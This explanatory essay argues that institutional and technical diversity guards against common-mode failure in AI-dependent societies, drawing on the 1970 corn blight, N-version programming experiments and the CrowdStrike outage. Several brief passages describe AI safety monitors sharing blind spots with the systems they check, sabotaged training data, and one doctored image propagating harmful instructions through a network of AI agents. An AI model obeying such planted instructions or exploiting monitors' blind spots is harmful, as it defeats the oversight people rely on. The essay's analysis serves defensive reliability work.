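# Institutional and intellectual diversity as a defence against common-mode failure in societies that rely on AI

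## What common-mode failure is and how diversity is meant to prevent it

Common-mode failure is the failure of several parts of a system at once, for the same reason. Engineers use the term for backup parts that a single cause can disable together, but it also occurs wherever many people rely on one design, one supplier or one way of reasoning. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect it to become more common as organisations of every kind come to depend on a few AI systems. They propose diversity as a defence, with several institutions, analytical methods and technical designs at work on the same task so that one flaw cannot defeat all of them. The idea is older than AI, and one of its best-known examples comes from farming.

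### The corn blight of 1970

To produce hybrid corn seed, a company has to stop one of the two parent lines from pollinating itself. Crews used to do this by pulling off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. From the early 1960s, American companies had a cheaper option in plants with "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm", which make no working pollen because of genes outside the cell nucleus that pass down from the mother plant. By 1970, according to Bauer in *The Corn Blight Problem*, an estimated 85 to 90% of the corn crop contained this cytoplasm.

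Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, was a minor nuisance in the United States until a new race of the fungus adapted to the Texas cytoplasm. Between February and June 1970, the new race spread from Florida through the southeastern states. Winds then carried the spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. According to Bauer, national production fell about 700 million bushels short of the original forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of roughly 15%, and some fields lost nearly everything. Drought caused part of that shortfall, so the blight's exact share is unknown. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) also puts the loss at 15%, worth $1 billion at the time. The 25% figure in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* looks too high, unless it counts infected corn as well as lost corn.

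In the spring of 1970, according to AgWeb, the Illinois plant scientist Art Hooker pointed out that corn breeders were using many different inbred lines, which gave the hybrids real genetic variety. But nearly all the hybrids had the same cytoplasm, and the weakness was in the cytoplasm, so that variety did not protect them.

Specialists still disagree about whom to blame. Bruns describes an over-reliance on the Texas lines and notes that the dangerous race of the fungus was known in the Philippines as early as 1961. Balint-Kurti and Pataky, in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, reject the textbook story of a blunder by breeders. They see the epidemic as an unlucky and unusual consequence of a useful advance, and say that public researchers dealt with it quickly. Their reading may be the less comforting one for anyone worried about AI, because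 it implies that a sensible, money-saving choice was enough to cause an epidemic when many companies made it at once.

The epidemic lasted a single year, and Bauer attributes its end mostly to the weather, which was cool and dry at the right moment in 1971. Farmers also planted more resistant seed that year than anyone had expected, but about 55% of the acreage surveyed in the Corn Belt still had slight or mild infection in August, in a year of record yields. The blight is therefore good evidence that uniformity can turn one flaw into a national loss, but weaker evidence that diversity ended the epidemic. It did alarm scientists about other crops and led to a 1972 report on their genetic vulnerability, as the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) recounts.

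### Redundancy, diversity and independence

American agriculture in 1970 had plenty of redundancy, which means having more than one part able to do the same job. If hail flattened one farm, thousands of others could still supply corn. But American agriculture lacked diversity, which means having parts that do the same job in different ways, so that they tend to fail in different circumstances. Redundancy alone protects against problems that strike parts one at a time. A monoculture, in which nearly everyone uses the same design, can be highly redundant and still fail all at once.

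Common-mode failure also differs from a cascade, in which a fault passes from one part to the next. In a common-mode failure, the parts don't need to interact, only to share a weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a small experiment that shows a cascade. A language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer under 60%, as each rewrite inherited the errors of the one before.

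A failure can spread from one system to another and also depend on a weakness they share. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which one doctored image set off harmful instructions that spread through a simulated network of up to a million AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The instructions kept spreading only because each new recipient was vulnerable to the same trick.

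How much protection a second part gives depends on independence, the condition in which one part's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Take two checks on the same piece of work. The first misses a fault with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂. Then

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two checks' misses tend to coincide. It is zero if the checks are independent, positive if their errors are correlated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If they never miss the same fault, the covariance is −0.01 and nothing gets past both. If they always miss the same faults, the covariance is +0.09 and 10% still get through, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed. Each check is 90% reliable in both cases, so you can't work out how many faults will get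 past both from their individual reliability alone.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this formula to software that one AI system writes and another inspects. The paper proposes dividing the rate at which faults escape by the rate expected if the two systems' errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, a ratio above 1 means they are correlated, and a ratio below 1 means the pair does better than independent checks would.

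The ratio can easily exceed 1 without any contact between the checkers. Suppose four-fifths of faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the remaining fifth are hard and each checker misses 30%. Each checker then misses 10% of faults overall. Even if their misses are independent on any given fault, both miss 2% of all faults, double the 1% that overall independence would give, because both are more likely to miss the hard ones. Ghanem expects shared training to make this worse, since a model prone to writing a certain flaw is also prone to seeing nothing wrong with it. This is plausible, but Ghanem labels it a hypothesis where AI writes, defends and attacks the same software, because nobody has measured all three together.

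Reliability engineers often use a cruder model, the beta-factor. Beta is the share of a part's failures that come from a common cause, which disables all similar parts together. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of the time. If beta is one-fifth, 2 percentage points of each checker's 10% miss rate are shared by all three, and the other 8 are independent. All three then miss the same fault about 2% + (8% × 8% × 8%), or 2.05%, of the time, roughly twenty times as often as fully independent checkers.

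| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

The miss rate in the right-hand column can't fall below 2%, no matter how many more checkers of the same kind are added, and a fourth barely changes it. Reducing what the checkers share helps more. Two checkers with a beta of one-tenth let through about 1.8% of faults, which is better than any number of checkers with a beta of one-fifth. Adding a much worse checker to the original three, one that misses 30% of faults but does so independently of the others, lowers the combined miss rate to about 0.6%, a much larger improvement than another checker like the first three would bring.

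The model oversimplifies. Real weaknesses may affect two parts out of three, and beta is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. But the floor matters for current AI safety practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no single safeguard is reliable and that developers may need "defence-in-depth", for example a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Whether four such layers behave like the left-hand column or the right depends on how many weaknesses they share.

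Diversity protects corn fields differently from checkers, though people who argue for diversity sometimes treat the two as the same. Only one checker has to catch a fault to stop it, so diverse checkers let fewer faults through in total. Every field that fails is a loss of food, so diversity among fields mostly changes the timing of losses. Suppose there are ten equally productive varieties, each with a 1-in-50 chance of being wiped out in any year. The average loss is 2% a year whether farmers plant one variety or all ten. If they plant one, they lose the whole crop about once every fifty years. If they plant all ten, and the varieties' diseases are independent, they lose some of the crop in about 18% of years and almost never lose all of it. Diversity therefore helps if a total loss is far worse than ten partial ones, as it would be with food, but not if the harm is simply proportional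 to the amount lost.

### The argument applied to AI

The case for diversity in societies that use AI rests on four premises.

1. AI spreads the same tools widely, across organisations that used to work in their own ways.
2. Organisations that share a tool share its flaws.
3. Different institutions, methods and designs have fewer flaws in common.
4. People can coordinate, that is, act jointly towards a shared aim, with common goals or interfaces (agreed ways for their systems to connect) and without common methods.

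If all four premises hold, a society can use several different designs or methods for the same task (a polyculture) and still coordinate. The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is partly the conceptual point that coordination differs from uniformity, and partly an empirical assumption that coordination does not keep turning into uniformity in practice. The argument also depends on a value judgement that avoiding rare, large, simultaneous failures is worth the drawbacks of diversity the rest of the time.

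*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, offers recent support for the claim that the same tools are spreading. It describes AI becoming essential to running the American energy grid, transport and communications networks, while hundreds of billions of dollars of expected investment go to a handful of companies. This shows dependence and concentrated investment, but it does not show that a water utility in Ohio and a railway in Texas rely on the same model, which a common-mode failure would require.

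Hammond and colleagues explain how different AI agents come to share the same flaws. Only rich companies can afford to train a leading model, so there are few such models, and developers build many agents on top of each. These agents may have different brand names and do different work, but they share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data makes this worse, as does training models on text that other models wrote. The report also mentions a trend in the other direction, since newer developers had recently produced strong models more cheaply. Its suggested remedies include using a wider range of underlying models, watching for agents that behave alike, and rolling out updates gradually so that a bad one does not reach everyone at once.

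The argument is most open to challenge in its premise that different designs share fewer flaws, because people who work separately often make the same mistakes. Ghanem's list of what two AI systems can share shows how shallow their differences can be. They may have the same training data, ancestor model, training procedures, or surrounding tools and instructions. They may also use the same kind of verification or check against the same mistaken specification. Buying from a second vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestor model, but usually leaves much of the data the same. The corn crop had the same problem, since its many hybrids shared one cytoplasm. Ghanem has more hope for entirely different kinds of checks, such as a mathematical proof or a conventional program that scans code for known errors. These do not learn from the same text as the model, but they cover only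 the faults someone designed them to find.

Maintaining diversity is also a coordination problem. Each seed company saved money by using the Texas cytoplasm, and none had much reason to account for the risk created by its rivals doing the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that preventing failures that compound across many AI agents takes measures "that no single party can implement alone". Free choice may well lead to a monoculture, so the argument for diversity does not imply that everyone should be left to choose freely.

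Some support for a more plural approach to AI rests on grounds other than common-mode failure. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) attack "actually existing AI", the pursuit of autonomous machines that outdo humans, directed by a small group of engineers. They want money and attention to go instead to many research programmes, including ones that help people cooperate. One of their examples is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year, via OpenAI, in a language model that about 150 people were developing. They compare its ratio of capital to staff with that of the Soviet state planning agency in 1975. Their main complaints are concentrated power, slow productivity growth and damage to democracy. Someone could accept these complaints and still doubt that shared tools fail together, so the paper supports the argument's conclusion more than its premises.

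Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, approach the subject through resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" against AI risks. Making the models behave well is only one part of that portfolio, and they call resilience the most neglected part. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. A portfolio of defences is a kind of diversity, but they do not claim that the institutions must differ from one another.

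In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They cited the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They proposed more competition between developers and several regulators, ideally competing ones, instead of one. They also conceded that these measures might make a superintelligent AI, if one ever came about, harder to control, a risk that advocates of diversity tend to pass over. Narayanan and Kapoor think that prospect unlikely enough to go ahead cautiously, but a reader who finds it likely has reason to weigh their proposal quite differently.

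### What diversity costs

The most visible cost of diversity is duplication. The seed companies adopted the Texas cytoplasm to save on labour, and keeping a real alternative in 1970 would have meant paying crews to pull tassels in years when nothing went wrong. Similarly, an organisation that keeps two AI systems pays two suppliers and needs staff who understand both.

A less visible drawback of diversity is that some members of a diverse group will be worse than the best one. Say the best diagnostic tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the runner-up in 7%. If hospitals split evenly between them, the average error rate rises from 5% to 6%, and more patients are harmed every year in exchange for protection against a shared failure that may never happen. This matters most when each user relies on a single tool. When a user combines several, even a weak one can improve the overall result, as the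 mediocre fourth checker did. The drawback is also one reason the farming analogy is not conclusive for algorithms.

Diversity also produces more disagreement among checkers. If three checkers each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound work, three identical ones will all flag the same 5%, while three independent ones will together flag about 14%, and somebody has to look into each case. Requiring two of the three independent checkers to agree brings false alarms below 1%, but raises the share of real faults that get through from 0.1% to 2.8%. Better checkers reduce this trade-off, but no voting rule removes it.

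Settling disagreements also takes time, and some decisions cannot wait. Ghanem gives the example of a computer that is leaking data to an intruder and must be disconnected before a second opinion could arrive. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide beforehand which reversible actions a machine may take quickly, and audit those actions afterwards.

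## Programs written separately that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have tried to make programs fail independently, and have measured how far they succeeded. In N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s, several teams each write a program to the same specification without communicating. The programs run side by side on the same input and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer, so two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

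In theory, using several separately written programs makes a system much more reliable. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some enthusiasts concluded that the individual programs no longer had to be very good, and someone even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

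### The Knight and Leveson experiment

All this rested on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of it. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, uses radar readings to check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then determines whether to launch an interceptor.

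Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs failed independently, the probability that none fails on a given input would be the product of their success rates. Subtracting that, and the probability that exactly one fails, from 1 gives the probability of a joint failure. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the result at 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many and a difference of about 100 standard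 deviations. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

All the shared faults analysed turned up at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. One of these concerned three points in a straight line. The angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Faults that occurred in only one program were often plain slips, such as using the wrong variable. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch slips more easily and leave behind misunderstandings, which people tend to share. They did not blame the specification,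 because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results only in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

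Unrelated mistakes can also make different programs fail on the same inputs, as Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Many of the launch conditions hold if any group of points satisfies them, so a program that evaluates one group wrongly still gives the right answer whenever another group satisfies the condition. Mistakes in different programs therefore show up on the same inputs, those where no other group satisfies it. Bishop considers the launch task something of a worst case in this respect, so a tenfold excess may not be typical of other software.

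Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, partly because it used students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had originally drawn the fairly mild conclusion that N-version programming may well work, but less well than the independence assumption implies.

### Why separate teams fail together

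Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen even to teams that never communicate. Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. Every input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of those programs that would fail on it. On any given input, two randomly drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come up. Averaged over all the inputs that might,

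P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the first term alone. The variance, which corresponds here to the covariance between two checks, is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, because both programs are more likely to fail on the hard inputs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One occurs 99% of the time and causes no program to fail, while the other four each cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program then fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of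 the failures.

Because some inputs defeat more programs than others, more programs are also needed to reach a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, with no input defeating more than a tenth of them. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five voting programs if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen in their model. Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises that rate.

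Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give a more hopeful version of the theory, in which teams deliberately use different methods, so an input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulties under the two methods, which can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Programs written with method A have a 20% chance of failing on a geometry input and never fail on timing, and the reverse is true for method B. Every program fails on 10% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs. Two programs written with method A fail together on 2% of inputs, while a program written with A and one written with B never fail together.

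It is doubtful that anyone can arrange this in practice. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it for a real system, and the one data set they cite with a negative correlation came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Bishop describes some natural cases among faults in reactor protection programs. When one program failed, it always gave a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other always gave a 0 where the answer was 1, so they could not both be wrong on the same input. The theory is also less encouraging for majority votes than for pairs. Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods can sometimes do worse in a two-out-of-three vote than one method used three times.

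### The same experiment with AI agents

Teams of programmers are expensive, so N-version programming was confined to a few safety-critical uses. AI agents can write many versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original launch specification to 23 models running in five agent systems (such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex). Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, making 69 in total. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

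Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently. The ratio was about ten in 1986, but the drop probably isn't progress, because one very bad program raised the number expected by chance. It failed on 10,469 inputs and alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the Pascal programs, chance would have produced about 3 joint failures, and there were 419.

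Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about voting. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for three that vote, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. These results are less impressive because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures on their own. Any triple with at least two of those 27 never fails, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844. In the other 7,000 triples, at least two programs were faulty. Voting removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%. The remaining 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, similar to an ordinary faulty program.

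One very bad program also raises the single-program average considerably. The other 47 average about 173 failures. Voting did protect against picking the bad program by accident, since no triple failed on more than 419 inputs. That protection is useful, but much weaker than independent programs would provide.

Changing the agent system or the language reduced the overlap a little. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages.

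The experiment did not isolate the effect of the model, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) did in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models, mostly small or older ones, solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They then calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that gain real votes achieved. The table gives their results for votes among three programs.

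| What the three programs share or vary | Share of possible gain, if the same | Share of possible gain, if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helps most, and asking the same model for an unconventional solution hardly helps at all. But even the varied groups got less than half of the possible gain, and programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, where an independent program would be most useful. Groups of five programs from five different models were also less reliable than groups of five from a single model, passing every test 91% of the time against 94%. This is probably because better models had more programs pass the initial screening, and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

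### What the programs had in common

The most common mistake in the agents' launch programs was computing the wrong circle. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the triangle is long and flat. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the faults to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports this only in part. They found real ambiguity in two other conditions, where a program could measure an angle in either of two ways that give different results because of rounding. The circle mistake better fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that part of the problem is inherently hard, for AI agents as it was for students.

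Ambiguity mattered more in a project Bishop describes, in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. All the faults found by running the programs against one another came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification. The teams' different readings of it still gave some protection, since five of the seven faults occurred in only one program.

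The agents in the 2026 experiment came from different companies but were trained on much of the same text and worked from the same specification. Ghanem describes what each kind of sharing between AI systems is likely to cause and how to test for it.

| What two AI systems share | Likely result | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what normal code looks like, and the same exposure to sabotaged data | Disclose how far the data overlap, or plant harmless markers in public sources |
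| Ancestor model | Nearly identical errors | Compare their mistakes on a common set of problems |
| Training procedure or vendor | A bias towards work like their own | Have them judge work with its authorship hidden |
| Tools and instructions | The same configuration flaw in every role | Audit the configurations |
| Kind of verification | A checker that has learned the same blind spots as the builder | Measure joint misses for each class of fault |
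| Standard of correctness | A mistaken specification that passes every check | Have whoever owns the requirement review it |

Ghanem's ratio of actual to expected joint failures measures the overlap. To estimate it for a builder and a checker, an evaluator can plant flaws that the builder had no part in, then compare the share of these that the checker misses with the share it misses of the builder's own flaws. If the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the builder's, the ratio is 3. The planted flaws must resemble real ones, which may be the hardest part to achieve.

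### Several versions or one better one

Voting has usually improved reliability, even though some programs fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the 1986 data, the average group of three programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Bishop reports a fourfold improvement in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, and about a thirteenfold improvement in a later experiment on flight control.

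It is harder to say whether the same money would do more good spent on one program. Three versions need three rounds of coding, a more careful specification and people to coordinate the teams. They also need a way to settle disagreements when several answers are acceptable. Bishop's example is a railway junction where stopping either of two trains is equally safe, so two correct programs may stop different trains. Airbus used separately written programs on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, and that contact is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

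The agents' results give some support to Boeing's side. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests failed on any of the million inputs, so using any one of them would have matched the best votes and beaten the roughly one-third of triples that still failed. However, Codex's advantage was clear only in hindsight, and the results come from a single task.

One argument for writing several versions is that improving a single program brings diminishing returns. Testing finds the frequent faults first, and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each showed up only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also cite an experiment in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Achieving the same improvement through further work on the first version might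 well have cost more than writing the second.

Testing also cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. To be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many tests. The target for airliner software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level, for one version or for several. Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions would require fewer tests, but it is valid only if the versions fail independently.

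Writing several versions of a program is also a poor substitute for careful work on each, and vice versa. Bishop assumes, pessimistically, that all faulty programs share the same fault. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, a vote among three is no safer than a single program. At 90%, voting cuts the risk of a fault from 10% to 2.8%, and at 99%, from 1% to about 0.03%. Voting therefore reduces risk by a larger factor when the programs are already good, roughly the opposite of what advocates of mail-order software had hoped.

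Trying to prove mathematically that each program met a precise definition of the smallest enclosing circle would have exposed the agents' most common mistake, however many of them made it. A proof could not have shown which reading of an ambiguous angle was intended.

Cheap AI-written versions may be most useful before the software goes into service, when engineers can run several against one another, investigate every disagreement, and then use only one. Bishop's colleagues found 31 of 33 known faults in the reactor programs this way. The method would also have worked well on the agents' launch programs if the comparison had included at least one of the 27 perfect programs, because any faulty program would have disagreed with the perfect one on every input the faulty one got wrong. Two programs with the same circle mistake would have agreed with each other, so comparing only those two would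 not have exposed it.

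## The CrowdStrike outage and the shared software beneath separate organisations

Most organisations buy the software they depend on rather than commissioning their own, often from the same suppliers as everyone else. On 19 July 2024, an update from one of those suppliers, the American security company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals, airlines and banks with little else in common all lost machines that day.

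### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block almost anything. A fault there stops the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. New versions of Falcon therefore go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. CrowdStrike also sends out small files of rules describing suspicious behaviour so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack, and one of these files caused the outage.

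According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the underlying fault arose in February 2024, when the company introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. Each rule had 21 fields to compare with 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in its 21st field, meaning that any value would do, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

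CrowdStrike sent out the first rule with a real criterion in that field on 19 July. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it ran past the end of the list into invalid memory and crashed Windows. Because Falcon starts early each time a computer boots, many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

CrowdStrike had several checks, and all of them missed the fault. The 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a rule that matched any value. The program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that 21 values would arrive. Earlier rules had worked on customers' machines, but they also had wildcards in that field. The checks were redundant but not diverse, and a single test with a non-wildcard value in the 21st field would have exposed the problem.

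### Who failed and who escaped

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft's David Weston said the disruption was so large because CrowdStrike's customers "run many critical services" (quoted in Gately, 2024, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*). Market share is therefore a poor guide to this kind of risk, because a product that few computers run can still be common among those that check in passengers or admit patients. The customers had also made a sensible choice, much as the seed companies had in the 1960s, since a careful hospital ought to buy good security software.

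The crashes were a common-mode failure, but some of their consequences did cascade, as when cancelled flights left crews in the wrong cities.

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use the faulty file. Windows computers with a different security product were also unaffected, which is why China, where few organisations use CrowdStrike, saw little disruption. Some CrowdStrike customers on Windows avoided the outage because they had a version of Falcon from before February, or because their machines happened to be off until CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27.

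Falcon had also crashed some Linux machines earlier in 2024, while Windows machines kept running. An airline with half its check-in desks on each system might have had two partial outages that year instead of a complete one. As with the varieties of corn, diversity would have changed the timing of the losses more than the total.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but its customers took days to recover. Computers stuck in a loop of restarts often could not download the correction, so staff had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, which is close to normal because the number varies by about 1% from week to week.

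### The argument over software monoculture

Security researchers had been debating this kind of risk for two decades. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems was itself a danger, because one flaw could expose nearly every computer to attack. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they compared this to monoculture in farming and wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. The report caused a row, partly because its publisher was a trade group that many people saw as Microsoft's adversary, and partly because Geer's employer dismissed him over it.

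The 2024 outage only loosely supports their argument. It involved no attacker, the flaw was not Microsoft's, and more than 99% of Windows computers kept working. A policy aimed at dominant operating systems would probably not have covered a security company with software on fewer than one in a hundred machines.

Critics at the time mostly made practical objections. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that an organisation with two operating systems has more vulnerabilities to track, and that patching and careful configuration already make a mass failure less likely. Bradner (2004) agreed that ten systems with no common code would leave only about a tenth of an organisation exposed to any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010).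 Schneier wrote that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff, that two systems are little better than one in any case, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Whether that last point matters depends on what an organisation fears. Suppose each operating system has a 5% chance in any year, independently of the other, of a serious flaw that attackers find first. With one system, the organisation has a 5% chance of a break-in that could reach every machine. With two, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 9.75%, but the chance of a break-in to both in the same year is only 0.25%. Two systems are therefore better for a hospital that could not survive losing all its computers, but an intelligence agency should prefer one if it could not survive a single leak.

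Birman and Schneider's reply, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), is based on how attackers respond to defences. (This is Fred Schneider, not Bruce Schneier.) Attackers can exploit badly configured machines, flaws in the software, or people's misplaced trust. A single platform makes bad configuration easier to prevent, because experts can work out safe settings once and apply them everywhere. Attackers then turn to software flaws, where uniformity does help them. Birman and Schneider recommend keeping the monoculture and having computers add variety automatically, which they call automated diversity. Neither safe settings nor automated diversity does much against someone who tricks an employee into giving away a password.

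Randomised memory layout is the best-known form of this artificial diversity. Many attacks make a program jump to instructions at a particular address in memory. If every copy keeps its instructions at the same address, one attack works on all of them. An operating system can shuffle the addresses so that the attacker has to guess. With 256 equally likely positions, an attack designed for one of them would succeed at the first attempt on only about 33,000 of 8.5 million machines. Staff still have only one system to learn and patch, so most of the objections about cost don't apply.

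The protection is narrow, however. A wrong guess often crashes the program, so the victim may suffer an interruption instead of a takeover. An attacker who can first get the program to reveal an address does not need to guess. Shuffled copies also share all their logic. Windows has randomised its memory layout since 2007, but this did not help in July 2024 because the 21st value was missing however the memory was arranged.

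### Cheaper protections

CrowdStrike could have contained the 2024 outage most cheaply by sending the file to a few machines first. If it had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and the company would have known within minutes that something was badly wrong. It now releases these files in stages, pausing after each to check for problems, and gives customers more control over when and where to install them. A staged release briefly creates diversity, with some computers on the new version and the rest on the old, without anyone paying for a second product.

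Staged release works only for faults that show up quickly. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs had been on customers' machines since February, and releasing that version of Falcon more slowly would not have revealed it. Similarly, if a medical AI system misread one type of scan slightly too often, a trial group of hospitals might not notice for months. Staging also delays protection against new attacks for customers in the last group.

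| Protection | Likely effect in July 2024 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Second operating system or security supplier | Some of each organisation's machines keep working | Flaws common to both, and more products to patch |
| Randomised memory layout | None | Errors in a program's logic |
| Staged release | A small fraction of the machines crash | Faults that stay hidden, and attacks on software already installed |
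| Rollback to the previous version | Saves machines that have not yet crashed | Machines that cannot receive the correction |
| Manual fallback | Essential work continues slowly | Work too fast or too large for people to take over |

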